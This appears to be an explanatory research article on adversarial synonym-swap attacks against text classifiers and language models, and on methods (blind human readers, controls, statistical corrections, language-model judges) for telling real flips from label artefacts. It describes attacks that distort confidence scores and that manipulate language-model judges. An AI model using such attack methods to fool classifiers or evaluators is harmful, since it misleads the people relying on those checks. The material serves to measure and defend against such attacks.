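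The attacks accept a change to the input only if the predicted class stays the same. Accuracy therefore doesn't change, and a test that counts only flips would miss the attacks. Obadinma and colleagues found them highly effective on two kinds of image classifier, including when the attacker could see only the model's output.

They also prove how bad the calibration error can get. Let q be the classifier's accuracy and K the number of classes. In the worst case, every correct answer has the lowest possible confidence, 1/K, and every wrong answer has a confidence of 100%. Correct answers then contribute an error of 1 − 1/K each, and wrong answers an error of 1 each, so the total is

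q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

For a classifier with two labels and an accuracy of 90%, the largest possible calibration error is 55 points. The classifier would have to be 100% confident in all its wrong answers and only 50% confident in all its right ones.

These experiments show what is possible with images, where an attacker can make many tiny changes. Word swaps are coarser, so an attacker may not be able to reach such extreme scores with text. But a word-substitution attack can continue after the first flip until the confidence is high. An attacker who knew that a reviewer trusted scores above 90% could search for altered texts that score above that threshold.

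### Confidence that language models state in words

A developer can ask a language model for a confidence score along with its answer, and it might reply "A, 80%". The model generates this number as text, so it can differ from the softmax probability of the answer.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) compares the confidence that models stated on SST-2 sentences and on the altered versions from *Adversarial GLUE*. Annotators had checked that the altered versions kept their sentiment, so mistakes on them should mostly be real errors. The models' accuracy fell on the altered versions, but their stated confidence fell by at most 5%, so low stated confidence would have been a poor warning of these errors.

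Most of the experiments used question answering, with 200 questions each from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, MedMCQA, which has medical exam questions, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The attacks were meant to lower the model's stated confidence without changing the meaning of the question. One was a version of TextFooler that ranks words by how much removing them lowers this confidence.

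Across Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, this attack reduced stated confidence on 29.3% of the questions, by an average of 18.5 points on those questions and 5.8 points over all questions. It also changed 22.2% of the answers that had been correct, although it wasn't designed to. The table shows the results on StrategyQA, which is the closest of the three to a sentiment task because its questions have two possible answers.

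| How the model gives its confidence | Llama-3-8B: stated confidence | Llama-3-8B: correct answers changed | GPT-3.5: stated confidence | GPT-3.5: correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after reasoning step by step | 92.4% → 86.4% | 15.7% | 94.7% → 93.7% | 6.8% |
| For each step, then overall | 83.6% → 66.2% | 22.2% | 85.2% → 71.1% | 21.4% |
| Average of several sampled answers | 89.9% → 74.3% | 46.2% | 95.2% → 90.4% | 18.7% |

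Asking for a score at each step produced lower and less stable confidence. With sampled answers, GPT-3.5's average stated confidence was still above 90% after the attack had changed almost a fifth of its correct answers.

Stated confidence also depends little on the text. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important. Even with most of the question missing, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level, while the answers changed increasingly often. Telling the models to change how confidently they answered had a much larger effect. A high score may therefore reflect how the model usually expresses confidence more than how well it understood the question.

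The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on a smaller scale and reached the same conclusions. An attack that substitutes, moves or deletes words lowered the average stated confidence of both models by about five points. It changed 13.3% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 26.6% of Llama-3-70B's. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may state their confidence more accurately.

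### Labels without scores

When a service returns only a label, the starting margin, the swing and the final confidence are unavailable. A stand-in classifier can supply scores, but the service's own confidence in the same text may be much higher or lower. The number of swaps needed for a flip isn't a good substitute either, because it also depends on how well the attack searched.

Language models often choose their words at random, according to the probabilities they assign, so the same request can get different answers. Suppose a model answers "positive" 60% of the time for both the original and the altered review. If we ask once about each, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the swap had no effect.

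Repeating each request helps to estimate the probability, but a precise estimate takes many repetitions. If 13 of 20 answers are positive, the estimate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Repetition also reveals less at a sampling temperature close to zero, where the model nearly always returns its most likely answer, so 20 identical answers don't show that it gave that answer a high probability.

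Hu and colleagues controlled for random variation by sending unchanged questions again and counting the wrong answers. Jev got 4 of 2,388 wrong, or 0.17%. Hu and colleagues also sent each original and altered text three times. They counted an attack as successful only if at least two of the original answers were right and at least two of the altered ones were wrong. Random variation is therefore very unlikely to explain the 9.1% of correct decisions that flipped after synonym swaps.

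## How to judge whether a flip is real

A classifier's scores don't show whether a flip is real or a label artefact, so people have to read the altered texts. The procedure below uses the methods that worked in earlier human studies and adds controls that most of them lacked. It assumes a classifier with two labels.

1. If the classifier can give different answers to the same text, run each original and altered text repeatedly and keep only the flips that recur.
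2. Draw a random sample of the remaining flips, for example 200.
3. Ask five readers for the sentiment of each original text and five different readers for the sentiment of each altered text. Don't show them the reference label, the prediction or the other version. They may answer "positive", "negative", "neutral or mixed" or "unintelligible".
4. Mix in three kinds of control: unaltered texts, texts whose sentiment someone has reversed on purpose, and texts with the same number of random swaps.
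5. Compare the answers with the reference label to decide whether each flip is real, an artefact or indeterminate.
6. Correct the attack success rate, and use the controls to allow for the readers' own mistakes.

### What the readers see

A reader who has seen the original knows what the altered text is supposed to say, and may take "simplistic" as a clumsy way of writing "simple". Giving the two versions to different people prevents this. Hiding the reference label and the prediction also matters, because readers may agree with a label just because they were shown it.

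Readers can still often tell that a program has changed a text. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as changed by a computer. They had a reason to look for such changes, because they had read about them at the start of the questionnaire and answered a question about them after each text. Someone who suspects a bad synonym may work out what the writer originally meant and label that meaning instead. It is safer to ask only about sentiment at first and leave any question about tampering until the end.

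The readers also need good English, because a near-synonym may differ from the original word only in tone. Of the 378 participants in that study, 59 had limited working proficiency in English. Attention checks help exclude careless readers, and the participants recruited through Prolific had to pass two.

To judge whether a flip is real, people need to be asked about the sentiment as well as whether the meaning has changed. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, workers rated on a five-point scale how similar altered MR sentences were to the originals. The average ratings were almost the same, at 3.93 for TextFooler, 3.96 for CLARE and 4.02 for the single-word attack. But the share of answers that accepted the original label ranged from 69% to 93%, so the three attacks differed much more in their effect on sentiment.

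### From answers to verdicts

A text gets a reader label if at least four of its five readers choose the same sentiment. Suppose each reader has a 90% chance of labelling a clear text correctly, independently of the others. At least four will be right on 92% of clear texts, and at least four will be wrong on about one in 2,000. A simple majority would be right on 99% but wrong on about one in 120. The stricter rule leaves 8% of clear texts unlabelled, but the reduction in wrong labels is worth it because unlabelled texts go into a category of their own and don't count as failures of the attack.

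| Readers of the original say | Altered text: reference label | Altered text: opposite label | Altered text: neutral, mixed, unintelligible or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label | Real flip | Label artefact: the swap reversed the sentiment | Indeterminate: the swap made the text unclear |
| Opposite label | Real flip: the classifier was wrong about both versions | Label artefact: the label was wrong from the start | Indeterminate |
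| Neutral, mixed, unintelligible or disputed | Real flip | Label artefact: the swap made an unclear text clear | Indeterminate: the text was unclear from the start |

Whether a flip is real, an artefact or indeterminate depends on how readers judge the altered text. If it is an artefact or indeterminate, researchers can use readers' judgements of the original text to work out how it arose and whether to fix the attack or the dataset.

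### Three altered reviews

The following reviews and votes are invented. The first is easy:

"The waiter forgot our order twice and the soup was cold. We won't be back."

The reference label is negative, and the classifier also predicts negative. The attack changes "soup" to "broth" and "cold" to "chilly", and the prediction becomes positive. Five readers judge each version, and all ten answer "negative", so the flip is real and the classifier has produced a false positive.

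The next review is harder:

"A simple, tender film about two brothers. I watched it with my own."

The label and the first prediction are positive. The attack changes "simple" to "simplistic" and "tender" to "soft", and the prediction becomes negative. All five readers of the original answer "positive". Three readers of the altered version answer "negative", one answers "neutral or mixed" and one answers "positive". "Simplistic" is a criticism, but "soft" could be praise or complaint, and the mention of watching the film with a brother still sounds rather fond. The flip is indeterminate. It would have counted as an artefact under a majority rule, so asking five more readers would be worthwhile if much depended on this review.

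The last review comes from someone who gave a hotel two stars:

"The lift was slow and the pool was shut. The staff were lovely, though, and we would happily stay again."

The dataset labels the review negative because of its star rating, and the classifier also predicts negative. The attack changes "shut" to "closed", and the prediction becomes positive. For each version, four readers answer "positive" and one answers "neutral or mixed". The swap didn't change the meaning, but the flip is a label artefact because the original label was wrong. Someone who only checked whether the two versions meant the same thing would have called the flip real.

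### The three controls

Unaltered texts whose labels experts have confirmed are better controls than the sample's originals for measuring how often readers reject a correct label. The originals aren't enough to measure this by themselves, because some of their labels are wrong, as in the hotel review.

Including some reviews whose sentiment has been deliberately reversed shows whether readers notice a reversal. Someone who skims a long review may miss the one sentence that changed, and if many readers did this, researchers would wrongly conclude that the attack had preserved the sentiment. The IMDB contrast sets by Gardner and colleagues could supply these reversed reviews.

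The random swaps replace as many words in the original texts as the attack did, using the same source of synonyms but without consulting the classifier. If readers find that the sentiment has reversed in 12% of these texts, compared with 31% of the flips, poor synonyms alone would explain about 12 of the 31 percentage points. The other 19 would presumably come from the attack's search for swaps that lower the classifier's score.

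The random swaps also show how the classifier handles rewording not designed to fool it. If it gets 3% of these texts wrong while the attack succeeds on 60%, it is reliable for ordinary users but vulnerable to someone who searches for its mistakes.

With 200 flips, 200 random swaps and 100 of each other control, readers have 800 texts to label, counting both versions of each flip. Five readers per text makes 4,000 labels. This is practical, since Dyrmishi and colleagues collected about 3,780 sentiment labels.

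### When the classifier's answers vary

When a classifier's answers vary randomly, an attack can mistake a chance error for a real flip. Even at Jev's error rate of 0.17% on unchanged questions, an attack that tried 146 harmless versions of a text would find at least one chance error 22% of the time. The repeated runs in step 1 therefore need to be made after the search has finished.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the model's answers vary. The two-of-three rule that Hu and colleagues used is enough for a model as consistent as Jev, but not for borderline texts. If a language model answers "positive" 60% of the time for both versions of a positive review, a single run of each will make the attack appear to cause a mistake 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4). The two-of-three rule lowers this only to 23%. Requiring at least 15 "positive" answers out of 20 before the attack and at least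 15 "negative" answers out of 20 after it lowers the figure to about one in 5,000.

### Correcting the success rate

Multiplying the success rate by the share of altered texts that kept their label gives the share of attacked texts on which the attack found a real flip:

corrected success rate = attack success rate × label preservation

*Single Word Change is All You Need* reports both numbers for BERT on MR.

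| Attack | Attack success rate | Label preservation | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 69% | about 50% |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 83% | about 75% |
| Single-word attack | 93.5% | 93% | about 87% |

The correction widens the gap between TextFooler and the single-word attack from 21 to 37 points but doesn't change the ranking of the attacks.

The correction also assumes that the texts people rated represent all of the attack's successes. They don't quite, because the MIT group chose 100 sentences on which all three attacks had succeeded. TextFooler succeeded on only 72.4% of the sentences, so at least 21 points of the single-word attack's 93.5% come from sentences that the sample couldn't include. If none of those sentences kept its label after the attack, the corrected rate would be at most 67% instead of 87%. That is an extreme case, but a random sample of each attack's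 own successes would have ruled it out.

Multiplication counts every artefact as a failed attack, while another method removes artefacts from the calculation. If an attack flips 60 of 100 texts and 20 of the flips are artefacts, multiplication gives 40 out of 100, or 40%, and removal gives 40 out of 80, or 50%. For their twelve kinds of attack combined, Hu and colleagues report 46.3% with the rejected texts removed and 32.3% with them counted as failures. Researchers therefore need to say which method they used.

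For synonym swaps alone, Jev's attack success rate was 27.5% before the review of the altered texts and 9.1% after the researchers removed the rejected ones. The review kept 69% of the texts, so counting the rejected ones as failed attacks instead of removing them would give a rate of roughly 6%. This means the review rejected about three-quarters of the successful synonym swaps. However, the successful texts faced stricter checks than the others, and the reviewers were language models.

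### Correcting for readers' mistakes

Readers make mistakes in both directions. Sensitivity is the share of true artefacts that they recognise, which the planted opposites measure. Specificity is the share of texts with unchanged sentiment that they don't mistake for artefacts, which the unaltered texts measure. If t is the true share of artefacts among the flips, the share q that readers report is

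q = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the artefacts they catch and the second counts their false alarms. Solving for t gives

t = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The formula used earlier for forced choices between two labels is the special case where sensitivity equals specificity.

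Suppose readers judge 31% of the flips to be artefacts and are right on 90% of both kinds of control. Then

t = (0.31 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.80 = 26%

As a check, if 262 of 1,000 flips are artefacts, readers recognise about 236 of them and wrongly reject about 74 of the 738 real flips, so they report about 310 artefacts. Readers with these error rates report too high a share when the true share is below 50% and too low a share when it is above. If they reported 10%, the estimated true share would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for all the reported artefacts.

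The formula counts indeterminate flips as non-artefacts, so it works best when there are few of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension to more than two categories. The paper also requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. At exactly 1, the readers' answers contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

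The controls are useful only if readers are equally accurate on the flips, which is doubtful. Planted opposites are often blunt, while an accidental artefact may depend on the difference between "simple" and "simplistic". If readers recognised only 70% of the real artefacts, the true share would be 35% instead of 26%. Clumsy wording could also cause more false alarms than unaltered text does. If specificity were 80% and sensitivity 90%, the estimate would fall to 16%. Including controls in which only words like "film" and "waiter" have changed would partly address this, since these texts are clumsy but keep their sentiment.

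### Sampling error

With 200 flips, the 31% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The correction divides the margin by 0.8 as well, which makes it 8 points, and the controls add errors of their own. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources. For n flips, m₀ unaltered texts and m₁ planted opposites, with specificity and sensitivity written as s₀ and s₁, the variance of the estimate is approximately

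[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − t)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + t² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. With 100 controls of each kind, it is about 10 points, so the true share of artefacts could be anywhere from 16% to 36%. The unaltered texts contribute eight times as much to the variance as the planted opposites, because most of the flips aren't artefacts. It therefore makes sense to use more unaltered texts and fewer opposites. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten controls of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

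*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately, because the corrected estimate's variance grows as 1/J², where J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If readers were right on only 60% of the controls, J would be 0.2 and the error from the 200 flips alone would be 32 points.

A study should report results for each direction separately, since flips to positive and flips to negative have different consequences. Suppose the 200 flips contain 100 of each, and readers judge 20 of the flips to positive and 42 of the flips to negative to be artefacts. The pooled rate would still be 31%, but the separate rates would be 20% and 42%, with margins of about 8 and 10 points. Reducing each margin to 6 points would take roughly 200 flips in each direction. Each direction also needs its own controls, because readers may notice a new insult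 more readily than a new compliment.

### Language models as judges

Collecting thousands of labels from paid annotators is slow, so some researchers ask a language model to judge the altered texts. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label texts that attacks had altered to fool BERT. They also had it label the originals, which makes the correction possible. The table shows the results for their own attack. The estimated reversals assume that GPT-4o is equally accurate on both kinds of text and that every text is clearly positive or negative.

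| Dataset | GPT-4o matches the label: originals → altered texts | Estimated share reversed | Altered texts GPT-4o "fully understood" | People match the label: altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% → 66.2% | 30% | 38% | 70.4% |
| Yelp | 98.4% → 94.7% | 4% | 32% | Not tested |
| IMDB | 93.3% → 91.9% | 2% | 68% | 90.6% |

The Yelp row shows that a text can keep its sentiment even if much of it is hard to follow.

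The figures in the last column come from ten volunteers, who labelled 50 altered texts per attack and dataset. They are close to GPT-4o's figures, but the volunteers and GPT-4o judged different versions of the texts, because the attack had a larger query budget for the volunteers' texts. Even on identical texts, similar averages wouldn't prove that two judges agreed about individual texts, because judges who each reject 34% of the texts could disagree about as many as 68% of them.

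A model can also compare the two versions instead of labelling them. In *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, an MIT news office article on the single-word research (Chandler, 2025), senior researcher Kalyan Veeramachaneni says that another large language model interprets and compares their meanings. If it finds that the meanings match but the classifier labels the versions differently, the altered sentence counts as adversarial. The research paper describes a different check, which measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder and human ratings.

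Comparing the meanings of the original and altered texts would wrongly count the hotel review as a real flip, because "shut" and "closed" mean the same but the label was already wrong. It could also reject a real flip in which a detail changed but the sentiment didn't. A language model used as a judge should therefore do the same task as the human readers, who see one text without its label and choose from four answers.

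### When a swap fools the judge too

In the earlier review of a date-night romance, replacing "charming" with "winsome" produced a real flip from positive to negative. But if a language model judging the text also misreads "winsome" and labels it negative, its label matches the classifier's and contradicts the reference label. The verdict table then wrongly counts the flip as a label artefact, so the classifier's error appears correct.

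This is a realistic danger because synonym swaps also change the answers of language models, including the one that Guo and colleagues call GPT-4o. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that attackers can manipulate language-model judges, and that the danger depends heavily on the model and the wording of its prompt. They attacked judges of tasks including translation, summarisation and coding. They didn't test judges of sentiment flips, but their results are a reason to try more than one model and prompt.

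Ordinary controls, such as unaltered texts and planted opposites, wouldn't reveal a weakness that the judge shares with the classifier. Suppose 170 of 200 flips are real and 30 are artefacts. The judge is right on 98% of the controls, but the swaps cause it to mislabel a quarter of the real flips as artefacts. It then reports about 72 artefacts, or 36%. Correcting for the 98% accuracy measured on the controls lowers this only to 35%, when the true share is 15%.

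People would find the problem by labelling a random sample of the flips themselves. In this example, about 42 of the 72 supposed artefacts still contain the original praise or criticism. They need to check both the flips that the judge calls artefacts and those it calls real. On average, fewer than one of the 128 flips it calls real is an artefact, so checking only those would make the judge look almost perfect.

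A second language model is a weaker check, because comparing models cannot reveal a swap that they all misread. In the strict stage of their review, Hu and colleagues removed a text only if a model from another company confirmed that the correct answer had changed. They then compared the review's verdicts with those of Claude Opus 5.5 on 52 texts from several kinds of attack. Claude agreed with the first stage on 75.0% of the texts, but chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was therefore only 0.14. The strict stage had a kappa of 0.41, but the researchers had used the same 52 verdicts to adjust its instructions.

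A language-model judge can label all the flips while people label a random sample of them. Researchers can then use the human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the flips themselves, which avoids the problem with ordinary controls. Lee and colleagues show that this can be more precise than using the human labels alone, but only if the judge is good enough. Suppose the judge labels 5,000 flips, people label 200 of them, and the true share of artefacts is 15%. The human labels alone give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Adding a judge that correctly labels 95% of real flips and 95% of artefacts reduces this to under 4 points. Adding the fooled judge from the example raises it to about 8 points, so the researchers would do better to use only the human labels.
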